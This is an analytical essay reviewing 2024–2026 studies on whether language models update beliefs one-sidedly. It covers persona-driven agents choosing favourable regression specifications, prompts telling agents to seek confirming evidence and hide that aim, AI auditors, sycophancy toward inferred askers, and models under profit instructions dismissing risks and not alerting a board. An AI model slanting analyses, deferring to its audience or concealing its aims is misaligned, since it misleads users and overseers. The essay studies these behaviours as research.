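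Yang tested agents without personas and had to work with the beliefs they already held. Personas let an experimenter give opposite beliefs to copies of one model. If the copies then treat the same data differently, the prompt must be the cause. A difference between real Democrats and Republicans is harder to interpret because they also differ in many other ways.

### Opposite beliefs, same data

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents four questions on which researchers disagree: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. They wrote two opposing personas for each question and ran 20 agents with each persona. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked in ten rounds. In each round,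 an agent fitted ten specifications, reviewed its results so far and planned the next ten. After the last round, it chose one of its 100 specifications as its main finding.

The immigration data came from a survey that asked about 152,000 people in many countries whether the government should provide things like jobs, health care and housing. Each agent estimated how much support for this provision changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. Agents with the pro-immigration persona tended to report that support rises, while those with the anti-immigration persona tended to report that it falls. On average, the two groups' estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points. Among 42 human teams that had analysed the same survey, the gap between the pro- and anti-immigration sides was 2.8 points. Both gaps are large compared with the median result across thousands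 of acceptable specifications, which was a fall of 0.17 points.

The two sides' average z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of statistical significance) differed by 5.7 among the agents and by 0.6 among the human teams.

Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real relation with welfare attitudes. The two sides still differed by 0.008, so agents can produce part of the gap from chance patterns. Similar gaps also appeared with GPT-5.4. They appeared again when every agent had to estimate the same quantity, so the two sides were not merely answering different versions of the question.

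Miao and colleagues attribute this to belief alone, because no prompt asked for a particular result. But besides a factual belief, the immigration prompts gave the agent strong views on whether immigration laws should be tougher or looser, and the pro-immigration prompt described the agent as approaching empirical analysis "from this perspective". Every round also began with an instruction to recall its perspective. An agent could reasonably read all this as a request to argue for one side.

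These prompts also combine a prior belief with a preference for one answer. The question about gut bacteria separates the two better, because few people would hope for either answer. Agents told to believe in the effect still reported larger effects than agents told to doubt it, which suggests that a stated belief can be enough to shift the results. The gap between the human teams may also reflect prior beliefs more than preferences, because Miao and colleagues sorted the teams by how strongly they had believed the study's hypothesis beforehand and labelled the believers anti-immigration.

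### How the gap grew

In the first round, the opposing agents got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap widened substantially over the next nine rounds, as the agents explored different specifications, and widened substantially again when each agent selected its final result.

Two agents' notes show how the exploration could diverge. Both had fitted simple regressions that pooled all the countries and found that more immigration went with slightly less support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent recorded the estimates as "consistently negative". The pro-immigration agent wrote that the approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds", meaning that countries with more immigrants may differ in other ways that affect support. It decided to compare each country only with itself over time.

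That objection is sensible, but it applies equally to the other agent's regression. The remedy, comparing countries with themselves, didn't particularly suit the pro-immigration side, because across all the acceptable specifications it made a positive result somewhat less likely. So the agent seems to have looked harder for flaws in an unwelcome result without choosing a method it could expect to reverse that result. Two quotations can't show how often this happened.

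Across all the analytical choices, the ones that pro-immigration agents favoured tended to give more positive results (a rank correlation of 0.72). One example is how the agents measured immigration. Some specifications used the stock of immigrants, the share of residents born abroad, and others used the flow of people arriving and leaving. After adjustment for other choices, using flows multiplied the odds of a positive result by 5.3, while using stocks multiplied them by 0.11. Compared with anti-immigration agents, pro-immigration agents had 2.2 times the odds of using flows and 0.62 times the odds of using stocks.

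A fixed preference for certain methods is unlikely to explain the gap, because it was near zero at first and the agents moved apart after they had seen results. As with Yang's vaccine data, though, an honest analyst could do the same if she began with a strong belief about the answer and was unsure which specification to trust.

The final selection is harder to defend as a way of informing others, because a reader who sees only the chosen result cannot tell that stocks and flows give results in different directions. But the agents had little choice, since the prompt required exactly one final model and a results file with more would have been rejected.

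### What a reviewer can and cannot see

A separate AI reviewer checked the 160 final analyses for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy, and 137 passed. All the gaps described above come from these 137, and neither side's analyses failed significantly more often. Miao and colleagues also had three people with doctoral-level training in statistics review each of 40 analyses, without telling them the persona or that an AI had done the work. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40. The reviewers often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

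Reviewers read a summary of the specification the agent chose, but not of the 99 it did not choose. They could therefore judge whether the analysis was defensible, but not why the agent had picked it. In Yang's medical task, by contrast, the agents that protected their priors often used an analysis that a good reviewer could recognise as a mistake.

To detect selection among defensible analyses, Miao and colleagues propose the m-value. They collect a large set of acceptable specifications from agents with opposing personas and agents with none, then locate the reported result in that set:

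m-value = 2 × the smaller of (share of results at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

A specification picked at random from the set would have an m-value below 0.05 only 5% of the time. Of 897 specifications that the human teams reported, 13.5% had m-values below 0.05. Building the set for the immigration question took 4,392 specifications and cost about $100.

A low m-value means that a result is unusual, which may be because the analyst chose a method for the answer it gave or because she found a better method than most. The measure can also miss a mild but steady bias. An agent that always reported a result three quarters of the way up the range would have an unremarkable m-value of 0.5 each time. Detecting the bias would require comparing many of its reports.

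### Believing compared with being told to find support

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, separated a stated belief from an instruction to look for support. Their agents tested three hypotheses, for example that football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. Four models each worked under five prompts:

| Prompt | What it told the agent |
|---|---|
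| Standard | To analyse the hypothesis rigorously |
| Negative | That it suspected the hypothesis was false |
| Positive | That it was already convinced the hypothesis was true |
| Confirmation-seeking | To search for the strongest defensible evidence in favour |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | To maximise that evidence by any means, and to hide this aim |

The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the strongest prompt than under the negative one, depending on the dataset. Most of this difference came from the instructions to seek support. Bertran and colleagues call the difference between the negative and positive prompts modest, and the p-values under both were largely indistinguishable from those under the standard prompt.

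Besides stating a belief, the positive prompt described the analysis as the final, critical evidence the user needed for a paper in a leading journal. The results still moved little, but the prompt also included an instruction to be open about how strong the support really was.

An AI auditor that could see each agent's full working caught many of the instructed searches. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs under the first three prompts, and 53% and 57% under the two confirmation-seeking ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate was at most 8% under the first three prompts and at least 41% under the other two. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between prompts but did not close it.

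A stated belief mattered more in Miao and colleagues' experiment than in Bertran and colleagues', most likely because Miao and colleagues' agents worked through ten rounds. Their personas made almost no difference in the first round, before the agents had results to react to. The agents had to fit 100 models, read a reminder of their views before each batch and then choose one model, so a belief had many more chances to affect the outcome. But the two experiments also used different AI models, questions and prompts. Running Bertran and colleagues' positive and negative prompts through ten rounds, with and without the reminders, would help show how much the rounds and reminders matter.

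The evidence on human analysts is no more consistent. Bertran and colleagues point out that the first report on the immigration teams found only a weak link between the teams' prior beliefs and their results. Miao and colleagues took their gap of 0.028 from a later analysis of the same project.

### Political cues for a model with no party

In experiments on people, researchers usually try to strengthen an existing motive. Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four such political experiments on ten models, without giving them personas, in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*. The original studies, with 8,558 participants in total, asked for opinions on energy policy, fracking, carbon nanotubes, oil drilling, immigration, taxes and education. In one of these studies, some participants learned that they would have to justify their party affiliation (a directional cue),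 and others that they would have to justify their opinion (an accuracy cue). The directional cue made people side with their party more, but the accuracy cue had no effect.

Pate and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare the models' average answers with people's across the conditions of each study. Tau is 1 if the two sets of averages have the same order, 0 if their orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. No model matched people strongly in any study. The highest value was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini in the study with the justification cues, but the same model scored −0.26 in the study of oil drilling and immigration.

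This is good evidence against using these models as stand-ins for survey participants, but weak evidence about whether models reason with a motive. If a model has no party, a cue to defend its party gives it nothing to defend. Where the original studies split their results by party, Pate and colleagues compared the models with Democrats because most models lean left, but a slight lean is not the same as an identity that someone wants to protect. A model could also be strongly biased and still score badly, if it showed the bias in conditions where people did not.

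Missing answers weaken the comparison further. Pate and colleagues dropped a model from a study if it failed to give more than 10% of the expected answers in any condition. This removed 18 of the 40 combinations of model and study and left only three models with results for all four studies. In the study with the justification cues, the cues also affected whether some models answered. Claude 3 Haiku often failed to answer only with the directional cue, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so mostly with no cue. The remaining answers cannot show what the missing ones would have been.

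Asking the non-reasoning models to explain themselves recovered most of the missing answers but did not improve the match with people, so refusals alone do not explain the poor results. Pate and colleagues also gave some models demographic personas, including party and ideology, for the study of fracking and nanotubes. Every correlation was below 0.24 and none was statistically significant. But in the main experiment the models had supported both technologies in almost every condition, which left little variation to correlate.

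The biggest limitation for studying updating is that the answers are opinions on a scale from "oppose" to "support". Each model answers only after it has read everything, and no particular level of support is the correct response to an argument, so nobody can calculate response weights from these answers.

### Personas that answer before and after reading

Two other studies did compare answers before and after reading. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their stance on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Each person then read three Reddit comments on the topic and answered again on a five-point scale. Six models simulated every participant, using the person's first answer, their familiarity with the topic and a persona with details such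 as age, education, employment and personality.

With the real first answers, five of the six models showed no statistically significant tendency to err in one direction. Their individual predictions were still off by 0.64 to 0.82 points on average. The models changed their answers more often than people did but by smaller amounts, and their rankings of which comments were convincing had almost no relation to people's.

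The personas contributed little, and each person's starting belief was much more useful. In three models, removing the demographic details, the personality details or both had no consistent effect on accuracy. When all six models had to guess each person's first answer from the persona, they also got the final answers systematically wrong.

This provides little evidence about political identity, however. Pohl and colleagues deliberately avoided topics so close to people's identities that they would not change their minds. Their main comparisons also do not separate comments that agreed with a participant from comments that disagreed, so a model could exaggerate the effects of both and still look unbiased on average.

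They did find that wording could make a model's updates one-sided. After reading the comments, participants simulated by Gemini 3 Flash lowered their support by 0.54 points when the statement was that everyone should receive a basic income, but by only 0.05 when it was that there should be no basic income. Real participants lowered theirs by 0.43 and 0.36. An experimenter who used only one of the statements could easily mistake the effect of wording for a preference about basic incomes.

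Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, built personas of 526 American voters who had met in 2019 to discuss policy and had answered the same questions before and after the discussions. The models answered as these voters, read the same balanced briefing on subjects such as immigration and health care, and answered again. Five of the questions were about the opposing party, such as whether its supporters think clearly. The table shows the average change on a scale from 0 to 10, where a positive number means more hostility.

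| Who answered | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| The real voters | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

Wali and Tayyab conclude that the models fall back on stereotypes of the personas instead of reasoning from the briefing. GPT-5.1's result resembles the way a partisan hardens her views when she reads the other side's case, but hostility rose most among the personas of independents, on whom party loyalty should have had the weakest effect. It rose by 0.69 points for independents, 0.41 for Republicans and 0.37 for Democrats.

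In a control experiment, Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening or chess, and hostility fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. These articles contain no evidence about either party, so much of Gemini's apparent open-mindedness may come from answering after a long text. Compared with this control, the political briefing raised hostility by 1.25 points in GPT-5.1 and lowered it by 0.61 in Gemini. The briefing therefore had a real effect in both models, but the before-and-after change misstates its size.

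Even the corrected figures don't show asymmetric updating, because the briefing mixed arguments from both sides. We can't tell from the change in an answer which arguments a persona accepted and which it discounted.

### What a direct test would need

Several other studies come close to a direct test, but each lacks part of it. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) gives models political personas but tests how they respond to a user's identity and opinions, not to evidence. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), models with personas built from real participants can revise their beliefs after seeing other people's beliefs. Zeng and Zhang showed that the design is practical by matching good and bad medical news and asking for probabilities, but their model had no persona.

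Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, told models directly how to update. The models played a court that hears evidence from historical trials at London's Old Bailey, and one of the rules was "motivated updating":

posterior = χ × prior + (1 − χ) × Bayesian posterior

Here χ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the reasoner holds on to its starting belief. Despite its name, this rule makes the reasoner under-react to all evidence, whether welcome or unwelcome. With a prior of 50% and χ at 0.5, evidence that should take the court to 80% takes it only to 65%, and equally strong evidence the other way takes it to 35%.

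An experimenter could check a test's sensitivity by replacing the prior in the rule's formula with the conclusion the persona prefers. If a persona prefers the answer yes and χ is 0.2, the first term becomes χ × 100%. From a prior of 50%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would then move the persona to 84%, and evidence with a ratio of ¼ would move it to 36%. Its response weights would be 1.20 and 0.42. Cheng and colleagues found that large models can approximately follow such rules from a prompt, while small ones often fail.

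The main difficulty with an ordinary persona is that it comes with its own prior. In a hypothetical example, a model plays a Democrat and then a Republican, and each persona estimates the probability that crime fell in a city under a Democratic mayor. The Democrat starts at 70% and the Republican at 40%. Both then read a report with a 75% chance of being right and update by Bayes' rule.

| Persona | Prior | After "crime fell" | After "crime did not fall" |
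|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 70% | 87.5% (+17.5) | 43.8% (−26.3) |
| Republican | 40% | 66.7% (+26.7) | 18.2% (−21.8) |

Each of these changes is 1.10 in log-odds, and all the response weights are 1. In percentage points, however, each persona moves further on the news its party would dislike, so an analyst using that scale might wrongly conclude that the model plays unusually self-critical partisans.

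Measuring updates in log-odds removes this illusion, but the Democrat may still trust the report more when it matches what she expected. The experimenter can limit this by stating the source's reliability and giving both personas the same base rate, for instance that crime fell in half of comparable cities. The experimenter should check that both personas start at 50%, and repeat the test with base rates of 20% and 80%, so that welcome reports sometimes contradict the prior. A third persona who lives abroad and cares about neither party would be a neutral control.

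She should also keep the belief, the preference and any instruction in separate prompts. One prompt would say only that the character is a Democrat, another would add that she hopes the mayor succeeded, and a third would tell the model to defend the mayor's record. If an asymmetry appeared only with the third prompt, the model would be following an instruction to argue. If it appeared with the first, the prior could no longer explain it, although the model might just be portraying a partisan as it predicts partisans would behave.

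## If a model updates one-sidedly, whose motive does that show?

One-sided updating could show a motive of the model's own, but it could also come from a character the model is playing, an effort to suit whoever is asking, behaviour that training rewarded, or the habits of the people whose writing the model learned from. Experimenters can separate these sources by changing one at a time, but they first need a definition of "motive" that applies to a language model.

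### A definition that relies on behaviour

On a functional definition, a system has a directional goal if, across many settings, it treats the same evidence differently when the favoured conclusion changes. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to motivation in general, studying what models do and report without assuming any inner experience.

The change can be measured as a difference between two copies of a model:

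directional effect = log-odds of the claim when it is favoured − log-odds of the claim when its opposite is favoured

Suppose a coin toss decides which of two copies of a model favours a claim, and both copies start at 50%. Both then receive a hint that the claim is true, and such hints are right two times in three. The copy that favours the claim moves to 66.7%, while the other moves only to 58%. The directional effect, measured in log-odds, is zero before the hint and 0.37 after it. If both copies updated by Bayes' rule, it would be zero both times.

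The definition requires many settings because the wording of a prompt could explain a single result. For example, the words "your client profits from a high figure" might raise any number a model gives next. That explanation becomes unlikely if the effect also appears when the client profits from a low figure, and with yes-or-no questions, unrelated topics and other ways of giving the model a side.

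So's experiment with company documents meets part of this definition. In a follow-up, models told to maximise profit again dismissed more risks in all five industries. The increase ranged from 5.8 percentage points in healthcare to 20.0 in advice on mergers, though only two of the five results were statistically significant on their own. But the instruction to put safety first had no detectable effect, so nobody has shown that reversing the favoured conclusion reverses the shift.

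The definition leaves open whether the system feels anything, and whether it treats evidence unevenly knowingly or intentionally. The same questions arise for people. In *Bayes or Pascal?* (2026), Rigoli describes human motivated reasoning as an unconscious calculation. The mind works out a Bayesian posterior, then weighs what it would gain by accepting each hypothesis if that hypothesis were true and if it were false. In one example, the evidence gives climate change a probability of only 20%, but accepting it is worth 10 if it is real and 2 if it is not. The expected value of accepting it is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. If the expected value of accepting the opposite is only 2, the person believes in climate change.

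A computer could carry out both stages. But Rigoli reserves the word "belief" for the conscious result, so in his usage a giraffe does not believe there is food in a tree. No updating experiment can show whether a language model has beliefs in this sense.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, sets the question aside by writing of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-desire for something if we can interpret the system, from its behaviour, as desiring that thing. Congdon (2025) notes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers stipulates this definition and does not offer it as a theory of what desires are.

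### Is "motive" only a new name for the asymmetry?

A critic could object that this definition explains nothing. If a motive is just a tendency to favour one conclusion, then citing the motive to explain the tendency is like saying that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

The critic is right that an experimenter who has found response weights of 1 and 0.47 in a single task learns nothing more by calling the difference a motive. Calling it a motive becomes useful when it helps her predict behaviour she hasn't yet measured. A model with a goal should try other ways to reach it when one is blocked, but a fixed habit of under-reacting to certain sentences gives her no reason to expect that. For example, if she states the odds so plainly that the model can't discount an unwelcome report, a model with a motive might instead ask for a second report, leave the first one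 out of its notes, or pick the analysis that gives a more welcome answer.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) sets a similar condition for attributing beliefs and desires to language models. Their outputs must be stable enough that the best explanation is that the models are promoting goals. The paper judged the evidence from models' behavior in games to be suggestive but not decisive.

There is less evidence on asymmetric updating. In a small follow-up by So, with ten trials per condition, the profit instruction's effect on o4-mini fell from about 20 points to 3 when the model reasoned at greater length. A system pursuing a goal could have used the extra reasoning to build a better case for the profitable answer. The result better fits So's suggestion that the effect comes from shallow processing that longer reasoning can override.

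### Four sources and their tests

Each possible source of an asymmetry suggests a change that should remove it, provided that the experimenter leaves everything else alone.

| Source | Change that should remove the asymmetry |
|---|---|
| A character the model plays | Take away the character, or give it no preference |
| An audience the model accommodates | Give the answer a reader who has no preference |
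| A disposition formed by training | Retrain the same base model without rewarding the behaviour |
| Imitation of human text | Keep the later training and start from a model that learned from different text |

Reversing a preference is often a better test than removing it. If the asymmetry reverses when the character's hopes do, a general loss of accuracy can't explain it.

### A character the model plays

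A prompt can change how a model updates. Cheng and colleagues simulated a court that received the evidence from each trial in three rounds, with the most incriminating evidence either first or last. In some runs they prompted the court to follow Bayes' rule, and in others to follow the "motivated updating" rule, which makes a reasoner hold on to its prior. The table shows how often each model convicted after the first round in runs where that round contained the most incriminating evidence.

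| Model | Told to follow Bayes' rule | Told to follow "motivated updating" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.0% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.0% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.5% | 21.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9% | 51.3% |

Even the larger models, which generally followed such rules, did not always match them closely. If all the models had started with the same prior, holding on to it should have moved their conviction rates in the same direction. But Llama-3.3-70B convicted more often under the rule, while the three models above it in the table convicted less often.

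The prompt made the court stubborn without giving it a preferred verdict, but the result still matters for tests that use personas. A model that can adopt one style of updating on request may adopt another because it suits the character. The asymmetry would then show how the model portrays a partisan.

Taking away an assigned persona may leave a different character in place. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that models learn to simulate many characters from human text, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users talk to. It compares the model to an author. In one of its examples, a model continues a story in which David gives a colleague a lukewarm reference because he wants the job himself. Readers would attribute that ambition to David, not to the author.

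On this view, a motive found in a chatbot with no assigned persona belongs to the Assistant. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether this view is complete. The network might play the Assistant for goals of its own, or it might be more like a simulation engine with no goals. An updating test can't settle this, but some results would be hard to attribute to any character, such as an asymmetry that always favoured the same conclusion, even when the model played characters who hoped for the opposite.

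Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the model or the hardware. If so, a motive found in one conversation may be absent from the next, and an experimenter who wants to generalise has to test many conversations.

### An audience the model accommodates

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put questions from three political surveys to six models, varied who was asking, and collected 30,990 responses. On the 500 most partisan questions from one survey, the models answered more like Democrats than Republicans 70% to 77% of the time when the prompt did not mention the asker. This fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker was "a conservative Republican" and rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker was a progressive Democrat.

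On the main measure, which compares the spread of a model's answers with that of real Democrats and Republicans, the conservative asker moved the models eight times as far as the progressive one. Some of that imbalance arises because the answers were already close to the Democrats', which left less room to move further in that direction. Using the midpoint of each range above, the share of Democratic-leaning answers fell by 45 points for the conservative and rose by 15.5 for the progressive, a difference of about three times. In log-odds, the shift for the conservative is less than twice the shift for the progressive.

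Törnberg and Schimmel attribute the rest to the models' assumptions about who is asking. In another experiment, on 30 questions, the models had to state which answer the asker wanted to hear before giving their own. They named the answer typical of Democrats 75% of the time when the prompt did not mention the asker, 87% when the asker was progressive and 19% when the asker was conservative. When asked to describe the unknown asker, they nearly always suggested a researcher, pollster or academic. If the models already assumed a left-leaning asker, a prompt identifying the asker as progressive would have added little information.

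A model's guesses about the asker do not prove that such assumptions caused its answers. A model that leans left for other reasons might expect the asker to agree with it. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that such guesses may not reflect what drives a model's answers.

They also consider whether the models treated "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. They argue against this because the models furthest to the left without the cue moved furthest to the right with it (a correlation of 0.80 across six models). But models following such an instruction would end up in roughly the same place wherever they began, so those that started furthest left would also move furthest. The correlation therefore fits both explanations.

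A neutral asker would help but is hard to find. Telling the models that a university researcher was asking barely changed their answers. Telling them that the asker was an "ordinary American" or a retiree moved their answers slightly to the right, by less than a tenth as much as the conservative asker did on the same questions.

These were opinions, not updates, so they show how an audience could distort a test of updating, but not that one has. The experimenter can guard against this by using separate coin tosses to decide what the reader and the character each hope for.

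*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* supports separating a model's own leaning from its deference to the user. Models commented on invented news events that contained evidence for both left and right, and three AI judges placed each comment on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The researchers varied the user's political identity, the user's stated opinion and, for five of the 13 models, a persona given to the model itself. The persona explained up to 24.9% of the variation in where comments stood, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user's identity or opinion moved them, so a persona with firm views did little to stop the user from swaying the model.

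A user's identity and stated opinion also influence models separately. All 13 models moved towards the position they associated with the user's identity, but those that moved furthest in response to identity tended to move least in response to a stated opinion. Kimi-K2.5 was among the models most influenced by identity, yet it moved away from users' stated opinions. An experiment that varied only the user's stated opinion would miss most of that model's accommodation.

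Researchers can also look inside the network for the source of one-sided updating. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that disabling certain attention heads, which pass information between parts of a text, made models much less likely to give up correct answers to agree with a user, while leaving their factual accuracy largely intact. If disabling the same heads also removed an asymmetry in updating, that would be good evidence that the asymmetry came from the model's tendency to agree with the user.

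Reading a model's written reasoning is less reliable. According to *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), reasoning before answering makes models less sycophantic overall, but it can hide the remaining sycophancy behind justifications made up after the fact.

### Training and human text

Williams, Carroll and colleagues found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that rewarding a behaviour in training can lead a model to justify that behaviour in its written reasoning. The direct test is to train two copies of a base model, reward the behaviour in only one, and compare how they update.

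Imitation of human text is harder to test, because training a model from scratch on different text is expensive. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a cheaper method. They took the base versions of two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and further trained each on its own set of example requests and answers and, separately, on the other's, with three random seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases in the resulting models. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same later training.

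Itzhak and colleagues found little bias in the base models on the three measures they reported for those models. Later training brought the biases out, but the base model largely determined which ones appeared. So an asymmetry that emerges only after later training may still come from human text.

This result is limited evidence about motives. The two base models differ in size and design as well as in their training text. The later training used example answers rather than rewards, and the biases tested did not include asymmetric updating.

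Research on people suggests another way to tell whether a model's asymmetry comes from imitating people or from training that rewarded it for reassuring users. People favour good news about themselves and their party, but Thaler found no such bias about child survival from leukemia. If the model is imitating people, its asymmetry should be strongest on the topics where people are biased. A model rewarded for reassuring users might also favour good news about leukemia.

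### What a positive result justifies

If an experimenter has ruled out artefacts and differences in trust, and the asymmetry reverses when the coin toss comes out the other way, she can infer that the favoured conclusion changed how the model handled evidence in that task. If this happens across many topics, wordings and ways of handling evidence, she can attribute a directional goal to the system in the functional sense. She still can't infer that the system hopes for anything or knows what it is doing.

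She can use the four tests to learn how widely the finding applies. If the asymmetry disappears along with the persona, she can say that the character reasons with a motive, but saying this of the model would be too broad. The results also help a developer choose a remedy. The developer could rewrite a prompt that creates a biased character, hide the reader's hopes from a model that accommodates them, or stop rewarding a behaviour in training.

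The sources can overlap. If Marks and colleagues are right, later training works by changing the Assistant's character, and that character is drawn from human text. One change may then shrink the asymmetry without removing it, so the experimenter should report how much of it each change removes. If an asymmetry survived all four changes, its source would be unknown, and this wouldn't show that the network has a motive of its own.

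### What a null result justifies

A null result rules out only an asymmetry that the test was sensitive enough to detect, with the characters, readers and topics it covered. Opposite biases can also cancel out and produce a null result. In an invented example, a model's response weight for evidence supporting "yes" rises by 0.15 if its character hopes for "yes" and falls by 0.15 if the character hopes for "no". The weight for evidence supporting "no" changes by the same amount the opposite way. The reader's hopes have an effect of the same size. The table shows the weight for "yes" minus the weight for "no".

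| | Reader hopes for "yes" | Reader hopes for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Character hopes for "yes" | 0.6 | 0 |
| Character hopes for "no" | 0 | −0.6 |

An experimenter would find no asymmetry by testing only a hopeful character with a sceptical reader, or by testing all four combinations and averaging them. Opposite biases can also cancel in real results. After its original post-training, OLMo-7B scored −0.32 on a test of whether a conclusion's plausibility affects judgements of valid arguments, and +0.53 on the matching test for invalid arguments. Both biases were statistically significant, but their average is only about 0.1.

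A null result can also mislead if a model reports balanced probabilities but acts on different ones. One of So's documents described a night shift with far more near-accidents than other shifts. The instruction to maximise profit added 1.0 percentage point to the share of judgements that dismissed the risk. It also cut recommendations to tell the board by 10.5 points, a larger effect that measuring only the judgements would have missed.

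A gap between judgement and action does not always show bias. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of rain may sensibly carry an umbrella, and a model told to maximise profit may avoid taking up the board's time because it considers that time valuable. The experimenter therefore needs to give the model a choice with fixed payoffs unrelated to the favoured conclusion.

In the fertiliser test, for instance, she could ask the model to choose between a guaranteed sum for a children's charity and a gamble that pays the charity £100 if the fertiliser works. The model's instructions are to maximise the average payout, so it should take the gamble whenever its probability that the fertiliser works exceeds the guaranteed sum divided by £100. Suppose the prior is 50%, and a report that is right two times in three says the fertiliser does not work. The model then states a probability of 33% whichever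 side its client is on. But it keeps choosing the gamble until the guaranteed sum reaches £42 when the client profits from the fertiliser, and only until it reaches £33 when the client profits from its failure. The response weight calculated from its stated probabilities is 1 in both cases, but the weight calculated from its choices is 0.47 when the report is unwelcome and 1 when it is welcome.
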